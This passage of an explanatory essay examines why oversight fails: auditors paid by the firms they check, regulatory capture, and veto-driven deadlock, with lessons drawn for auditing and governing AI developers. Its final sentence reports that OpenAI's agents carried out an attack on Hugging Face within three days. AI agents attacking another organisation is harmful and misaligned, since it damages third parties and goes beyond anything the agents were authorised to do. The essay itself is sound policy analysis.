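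*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested these ideas in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

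Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which ran for two years.

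| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings without warning |
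| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers sent the colleges to some of the other plants near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, ordinary audits falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

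The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

The reformed plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary between plants). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

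The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, because they were the ones the regulator was likely to punish if their emissions were reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

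Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, since they introduced most of it as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Two years may also be too short to reveal whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked. By a rough estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

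Gujarat's regulator then changed its rules to require that auditors be assigned at random and their work double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie, which supported the research, notes that the regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 cites the study.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies made a similar mistake possible on a much larger scale. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and regulators had written their grades into the rules for banks and pension funds. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the bank that put together a mortgage-backed bond chose the agency and paid it. The bank could also approach several agencies and choose the most generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given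 its top grade in 2006.

The agencies also made honest mistakes, especially in assuming that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that suggests who pays an agency also affects its grades. It compared the grades given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The grades differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

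Having investors pay creates a different problem, because other investors can use a rating for free once it is known. This is partly why the agencies began charging borrowers in the 1970s, when photocopiers had made their reports easy to share. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to certain bonds, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. The final law replaced this with a requirement to study the idea, and regulators never put it into practice.

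Insurance offers another way to align the checker's interests with the public's. An insurer also takes its fee from the firm it inspects, but it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Trout wants governments to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would bar a developer from setting up an insurer of its own. Critics point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information. An insurer would also have a financial reason to prevent only the losses it might have to pay for, and losses from the worst AI disasters could exceed what it could pay.

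### Auditing AI developers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", which suggests each company will appoint and pay its own auditor.

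Large American companies arrange their financial audits in a similar way. The company pays the auditor, but a committee of its board does the hiring, which puts some distance between the auditor and the managers whose work it examines. But financial auditors also answer to a public oversight board that inspects their work and can fine them, while the accord's auditors answer to no such body.

METR, one of the embedded evaluators, has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs a company's invitation.

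State legislators have tended to leave the hiring to the companies too. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, published a redacted report and let the state's attorney general see the full version. The attorney general's access would have been an improvement on a purely private audit, but the auditor would still have had a reason to please the developer. The key clause in any state audit law, including Illinois SB 315, is the one that determines who hires the auditor and who can decline to renew the contract.

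Another California bill, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can keep out unqualified auditors and expose dishonest ones, but it doesn't change who chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's auditors were also on an official list before the reform, and plants could choose the most lenient.

A state could copy the Gujarat reform by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors from a central pool and paying a second team to repeat some of their tests. It would have to adapt the details, because there are few frontier developers, few people can audit them, and an auditor needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business is expensive. The second team's checks would also be harder to copy, because there is more room for reasonable disagreement about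 whether a model is safe than about how much of a chemical is in a sample. The second team could at least repeat specific tests and compare the incident logs with what the first auditor reported.

The state would also need penalties. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator had a record of cutting off their electricity. The White House accord has no comparable threat to back up an honest auditor's report.

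## Regulatory capture

An honest audit does little good if the regulator who receives it sides with the company. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered toward the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. It mostly affects how officials judge what they find, but it can also lead them to inspect and punish less.

### Why five firms can outweigh 100 million people

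Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five firms $100 million each and bring 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing from 80% to 40%. This would save each firm $40 million on average, so any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. The campaign would cost the public $400 million on average, but that is only $4 a person, so hardly anyone would spend an afternoon writing to a legislator to oppose it.

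Mancur Olson's argument about free riding explains why the firms can organise more easily than the public. Each of the five firms would like the other four to pay, but they can meet in one room and see who hasn't contributed, and here each has enough at stake to act alone. To match their $20 million budget, a campaign for the public would have to collect 20 cents from each of 100 million people, any of whom could free ride. Olson noted that large groups do sometimes organise, usually by offering members something that non-members can't get, such as insurance or a professional journal.

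The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators in 1971. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that firms with concentrated stakes have stronger incentives to influence rules than dispersed consumers do, so we should expect capture. Stigler thought that industries often want regulation, because licences and price controls can keep competitors out. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries took their business. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more lorries and where the railways' journeys were too long for lorries to compete much.

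Sam Peltzman offered a more moderate version in 1976, in which the regulator wants political support from both producers and consumers. Letting prices rise pleases producers and annoys consumers, and each further rise wins less gratitude and causes more anger. The regulator stops allowing increases when the support gained from the last one equals the support lost, so the industry gets only part of what it wants. The balance also depends on how much consumers notice. In the example above, the five firms would have a much harder campaign after a fatal accident, because people would no longer think they had only $10 at stake.

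Those five firms want a weaker rule, whereas Stigler was mainly concerned with firms that use rules against competitors. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a book they edited, Moss and Carpenter call capture that weakens rules "corrosive capture". They think it is now probably much more common than the other kind, partly because modern health, safety and environmental rules often cover many industries at once.

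### Money, jobs, information and outlook

Money is the most visible way to influence a regulator. Moss and Carpenter think outright purchase of influence is rare in the United States and unspoken exchanges are more typical, for example through campaign contributions. A donation to a legislator can influence a regulator indirectly, because legislators set agencies' budgets and can make agency heads' jobs harder.

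An official who hopes for a job in the industry could go easy on a possible employer, or she could be tough to show how well she knows the law. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal tested both ideas in *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* by following the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive. They were more willing to refer cases to the Justice Department or to name chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). The researchers also found some evidence of lawyers going easy.

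Their data begin only once the SEC has brought a case, so they leave out cases that an official quietly dropped. Michael Smallberg, of the Project on Government Oversight, raised a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found former SEC employees in contact with current ones long before an investigation reached litigation. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research inconclusive on whether the revolving door had weakened the SEC.

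Patent officials seem to behave differently. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The difference may depend on the kind of employer. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC benefits from hiring people known for toughness, and strict enforcement brings it clients, whereas a company that wants patents benefits from lenient examiners. An AI developer that hires its former regulators would be more like the patent applicant, although it might also value someone who knows how to pass a strict inspection.

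Regulators also depend on industry for information and sometimes for staff. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that rules for a complex industry can favour the industry even when officials are trying to serve the public, because officials need the knowledge of the industry's specialists. Such rules may still be better than a ban or no rules at all.

Officials can come to share the views of the industry they regulate, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. They sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public, so a ban on gifts or a waiting period before they take industry jobs may not change their decisions.

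### Japan's nuclear regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012. Its chair, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster", and the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

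Japan had two regulators. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines. The warnings reached them over two decades:

- In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. It told the operators that they needn't, and then asked them to write the justification.
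- After the attacks of September 2001, the American regulator ordered plants to prepare for severe damage, including the loss of normal cooling. NISA learned of these measures but didn't pass them on to Japanese operators. Kurokawa's commission thought they might have prevented the accident.
- From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations, yet gave it no specific instructions.
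- New earthquake guidelines came out in the same year. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing to meet them but left the timing to TEPCO, which had not finished the work when the earthquake struck.
- In 2008, TEPCO's staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. NISA received the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

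The commission also described how TEPCO fought stricter rules through the power companies' federation because it feared they would interrupt its operations and help people who were suing it. The regulators had long assured the public that the plants were safe, and a demanding new rule would have suggested otherwise. The commission called the regulators' relationship with the industry a typical example of regulatory capture. In September 2012, Japan replaced both regulators with a single authority outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and restricted its staff from moving back to that ministry.

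### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Democratic majority on the US House Transportation Committee published the results of its inquiry in September 2020.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these "authorised representatives", who owed a duty to the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied reported possible undue pressure.

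Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training turned out to be necessary. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on data from a single sensor.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and training, and an authorised representative agreed. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the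 pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful.

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Much of this was concealment, and officials can't judge a danger they haven't been shown. Better evidence of capture comes from other disputes the committee examined, in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. An expert panel appointed by the Department of Transportation had reached a milder conclusion in January 2020, that delegation was effective. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December. The FAA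 now has to approve individual representatives, and the law penalises company managers who interfere with their work.

### Proving capture

People often allege capture on much thinner evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite a letter from 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to take the railways' view more and more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it only shows that one lawyer predicted capture. Showing that an industry gained from a rule is not enough either. The economist Roger Noll observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

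Carpenter and Moss think a claim of capture should pass three tests:

1. It should say what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. It should show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. It should show that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Some famous cases of alleged regulatory capture lack good evidence. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. The evidence is more mixed for the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil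 spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had also wanted it to favour drilling.

The evidence of capture is stronger for Fukushima on all three tests. Protecting the plant from known dangers was clearly in the public interest, the regulators declined to require measures they had considered, and the commission documented the industry's campaign against stricter rules. It is uncertain how much of the regulators' leniency the campaign caused. The Japanese government had its own reasons for wanting nuclear power, so some of the leniency would probably have existed without lobbying. Establishing capture at the FAA would require showing that managers overruled their engineers because of Boeing's influence and not because they disagreed about the engineering.

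Carpenter and Moss accept that these tests may miss real cases, because intent is hard to prove. Cultural capture is especially easy to miss, since an official who sincerely agrees with an industry leaves little evidence of influence. But they think false diagnoses are currently the bigger problem, partly because people who believe capture is inevitable tend to recommend abolishing the regulator.

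Whether abolition makes sense depends on how bad the capture is. In the five-firm example, suppose the firms get the rule watered down until it costs them $300 million and brings the public $400 million. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the rule is worse than it should be but still better than none. If the diluted rule brought the public only $200 million, the capture would be strong, and the country would do better to repeal the rule or start again with a new agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, though most of their evidence comes from American agencies.

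They also argue that regulators can limit capture, since some agencies resist it better than others. Their book suggests consulting independent experts, assigning someone inside the agency to argue against its plans, and reviewing an agency's failures to act as well as its new rules.

### AI companies and their regulators

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize their own lack of knowledge ask the companies with the most at stake for advice.

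*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an early account by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table shows the kinds of influence that came up most often.

| Kind of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
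| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and working with academics | 10 |
| Choosing what information to release or withhold | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, and companies using rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups might pressure an AI regulator to protect their own work.

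Companies have spent heavily on politics since those interviews. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million on all issues. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It opposes strict state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored such a law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

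Stigler's theory treats an industry as having one interest, so this split doesn't fit it well. The split also gives the dispersed public an ally with money, although Anthropic may fund only part of what people want if they favor stricter rules than it does. Spending is poor evidence of success. Peltzman's model suggests that industry money should matter less once voters care about an issue, as many seem to have cared about AI in the November midterms.

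Even Carpenter and Moss's first test is difficult to apply to AI, because Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that we take the public interest from the laws a legislature has passed. This works better in the European Union than in the United States, which has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. The Act sets out duties, so anyone can compare later changes, such as the postponement of some duties, with what the legislature first passed.

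The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI comes closer to passing the other two tests. Several large technology companies and investors lobbied for federal limits on state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium. In December President Trump signed an order directing his officials to challenge state AI laws. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then his adviser on AI, had championed the idea. Policy moved toward what the companies had lobbied for. But Trump also disliked regulation in general and wanted to stay ahead of China, so it is hard to say how much of that shift the companies caused.

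*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader claim. In 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, it counts 249 instances of 27 patterns it associates with corporate capture. One of the most common patterns is the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The count is useful evidence of how companies try to influence policy. But a self-serving argument can still be right, and a company that makes one hasn't necessarily changed any rule, so most of these instances would not pass the second test by themselves.

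Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 written comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, a company's most persuasive evidence may be its own unpublished data, which it can present in a private meeting without citing anything.

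A company's support for regulation is as hard to interpret as its opposition. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Wei's interviewees suggested that a company might back such a law because it sincerely cares about safety, wants to look better than its competitors, or wants to make its existing practices mandatory for everyone else. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed.

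None of these motives shows capture, because a law can help its supporters and the public at once. SB 53 is also unlikely to keep newcomers out, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A better case for capture would have to show that, during drafting, a company got legislators to remove a duty that would have protected the public at reasonable cost.

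## Vetoes and deadlock in collective bodies

The members of an oversight body can have good evidence, judge it fairly and still do nothing because they can't agree. The risk grows with the number of members who have to consent. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 members of the European Union accept it is 0.95 to the 27th power, or about 25%. For the 193 members of the United Nations, it is about 1 in 20,000. For the proposal to have an even chance of unanimous acceptance at the UN, each member would have to be 99.6% likely to accept it. If only two-thirds of the members had to accept, a 95% chance for each would be enough to make the proposal almost certain to pass in either body.

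Real bodies can do better than this because their members bargain. Suppose 26 members would gain 10 each from a proposal and the last would lose 30. The 26 could pay the loser 35, less than 1.5 each, and everyone would gain. But once members can be paid for their consent, even the winners have a reason to withhold it. The proposal is worth 230 in total, so an equal split would give each of the 27 about 8.5. If each holds out for 10, their demands total 270 and the deal fails.

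### How many should have to agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of a required majority as a trade-off between two costs. If few members have to agree, each runs a higher risk that the others will impose something harmful on them. If many have to agree, that risk falls, but decisions take more time and bargaining, especially close to unanimity, where any holdout can demand concessions in return for agreeing. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The table uses invented figures for a body with 27 members.

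| Votes needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if deciding costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 60 |
| 18 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 62 |
| 22 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 110 |
| 27 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

Here a two-thirds majority works best for ordinary business, but a simple majority works slightly better in an emergency, when each day of negotiation does more harm. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want large majorities for decisions that could take away their property or basic rights, and smaller ones for routine matters.

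The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that a unanimity rule doesn't protect people from harm that continues when the group fails to act. If the river authority needs every town's consent, the factory's town can veto limits on the factory's waste, and the waste will keep polluting the water of the towns downstream.

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, uses the term "veto player" for a person or group that must agree before a decision can be made. In *Veto Players* (2002) he showed that the effect of adding one depends on how far its wishes are from everyone else's. Suppose the river authority limits waste to 60 tonnes a year, and each town will accept any limit closer to its ideal than 60 is. Two towns with ideals of 20 and 30 could agree on almost any cut. If the factory's town, whose ideal is 55, also has a veto, only limits between 50 and 60 can pass. Giving a veto to a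 fourth town with an ideal of 40 changes nothing, because it would accept any of those limits. Tsebelis found that coalition governments in Western Europe in the 1980s passed fewer important labour laws when their parties' positions were further apart.

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, explained in 1988 why joint decisions also tend to preserve outdated policies. Governments that fail to agree on a common policy can each act alone, but once they have one, it stays in force until they agree to change it. Any government that benefits from the policy can therefore keep it going long after the reason for it has disappeared. Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap. One of his examples was the European Community's farm policy, which kept paying for surpluses that nobody wanted. The trap isn't always permanent, since governments began a serious reform of that policy in 1992.

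### The Security Council

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can make a non-procedural decision only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for it. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block such a decision by voting against it.

A single veto can close down an overseer. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on how countries were evading its sanctions on North Korea, under a mandate that had to be renewed every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, while the panel was looking into reports that Russia was getting weapons from North Korea. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia's vote was enough to end the panel because the mandate expired unless the Council renewed it. If the mandate had had no end date, Russia would have needed nine votes to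 abolish the panel, and no veto from the other four permanent members.

Each of the five permanent members can also block any proposal to take away its veto, because an amendment to the Charter takes effect only if all five ratify it.

### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors partly because of a consensus rule. In 1994 its members set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol and required it to adopt its report by consensus. By 2001 the group had a full draft that would have made countries declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

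The other governments could have signed a protocol among themselves, but an agreement without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, had little appeal. Several of these governments had also objected to parts of the draft, so it might have failed even without the American decision.

Governments did get around a similar veto in 1996, when India blocked the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, from adopting a treaty banning nuclear tests. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

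### The WTO's Appellate Body

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel rules on the dispute and either side can appeal. Before 1995, under the WTO's predecessor, a ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This rule, called reverse consensus, made the adoption of rulings almost automatic.

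Appointments to the seven-member Appellate Body, which hears the appeals, still needed ordinary consensus, so any member present could block one by formally objecting. The United States began doing so in 2016, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. Each appeal needs three judges, and by 11 December 2019 only one was left. Other members had offered reforms that met some of the American complaints, but the United States did not accept them. It blocked the selection process for the 100th time in September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The request it had blocked in June came from 130 members (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*).

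A country that loses a WTO case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges. Countries have done this 25 times, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). But many others have chosen not to, and members still bring new disputes. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who heads the WTO, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. She has a point, but the system works only when the loser chooses not to appeal, so it gives the least protection against countries determined to avoid a ruling.

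### The shipping framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, gives no country a veto, but it has still deadlocked. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. Adoption required the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, under the pollution convention reproduced in acts.co.za's *Article 16 Amendments*. After adoption, the IMO normally treats silence as consent, so an amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage, object.

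IMO members met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States had threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). When Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The IMO's lawyers advised that procedural votes come first, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. The motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority, and Lloyd's List reported that it passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

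Opponents would have needed only 36 of those 106 votes to deny the framework a two-thirds majority. But adjourning was easier to support, because a government could please the United States without voting against a climate measure. Some of the 57 governments that voted to adjourn had backed the framework in April, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

In another, equally important procedural dispute, some governments wanted the framework to take effect only after enough countries had explicitly accepted it. The shipping association BIMCO warns in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that this would probably have delayed the framework well beyond 2027, if it took effect at all. The members never voted on the proposal.

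IMO members did not vote on adoption in December 2026 either. On the first morning of that meeting, the IMO decided to use the day reserved for the vote for further negotiation, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The members agreed on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. The outline leaves the emission targets open and includes an option for shipping companies to invest in green projects instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would start in 2029 instead of 2027. Even this version may not win enough votes, and every year of delay adds ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades, as the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) points out.

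The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing one could make it harder to agree on guidelines and verification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The wish for consensus therefore gave the opponents much of the power of a formal veto. American threats may have mattered more than any voting rule, since a country that fears sanctions can abstain under any rule.

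### The case for vetoes

Dominguez's argument is close to the usual defence of vetoes. A majority can pass a rule, but it often can't carry the rule out without the powerful members it outvoted, and those members may leave. In 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report criticising Japan's occupation of Manchuria. Japan cast the one vote against, which didn't count because Japan was a party to the dispute, and it then left the League. When smaller countries tried to limit the veto in 1945, the great powers made clear that there would be no UN without one. None of the five permanent members has left. They have other reasons to stay, but it's hard to believe that the United States or the Soviet Union would have stayed through the Cold War in a body that could outvote it on military action.

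Vetoes can also protect minorities. If the factory's town had no veto, the four towns downstream could make it pay for treating all the water, including sewage from their own houses. A veto means they have to offer terms it can accept.

But a veto protects a country only from decisions that would hurt it. Rising seas threaten the island nation of Tuvalu, and a veto at the International Maritime Organization would let it block a shipping rule but not stop ships' emissions. Its government is considering going to the International Court of Justice instead.

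### Other ways to decide

Weighted voting, which gives more votes to members with larger populations or financial contributions, reduces the number of vetoes but doesn't always remove them. Major decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, and the United States has over 16%, so it can block them alone. In 2010 the fund's members agreed to give China and other growing economies a larger share, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. The EU passes most of its laws with the support of at least 15 of its 27 governments, representing at least 65% of its population. At least four governments must oppose a law to block it.

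Reverse consensus suits decisions that apply rules the members have already accepted, and the EU uses a similar procedure for budget penalties. The WTO's experience suggests that a country that can't block rulings will look for something else to block. Protection from vetoes would therefore also have to cover the overseer's appointments and budget, for example by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive.

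An opt-out lets the majority go ahead while objectors stay exempt. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a member that objects in time isn't bound. In 1982 the commission voted to end commercial whaling, but Norway objected and still hunts whales. Opt-outs work badly when the country most likely to object is also the one whose conduct matters most.

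Members that agree with each other can get around a veto by forming a separate group without the objectors. Some WTO members have set up their own appeals system, in which arbitrators chosen at random from a pool of ten hear each case. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* puts the system's membership at 62, covering 60.4% of world trade. The United States isn't a member, so it can still appeal rulings to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear them. After Russia ended the UN's North Korea panel, 11 countries formed a monitoring team that can publish evidence but has no UN mandate.

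*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) suggests that agreement among China, the EU and the United States may be enough to deal with the main risks of AI, because so few places can develop advanced systems. If each were 95% likely to accept a proposal, all three would accept it about 86% of the time. But the paper found little agreement among them about what to do, and the United States has since rejected international control of AI. If each were only 50% likely to accept, the chance that all three would accept falls to 12.5%. Leaving out the other 164 UN members therefore helps much less when the three remaining parties disagree.

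### When a decision can't wait

Deadlock over shipping leads to years of extra emissions. After an AI incident, even a delay of days could matter, since OpenAI's agents carried out their whole attack on Hugging Face in three days.

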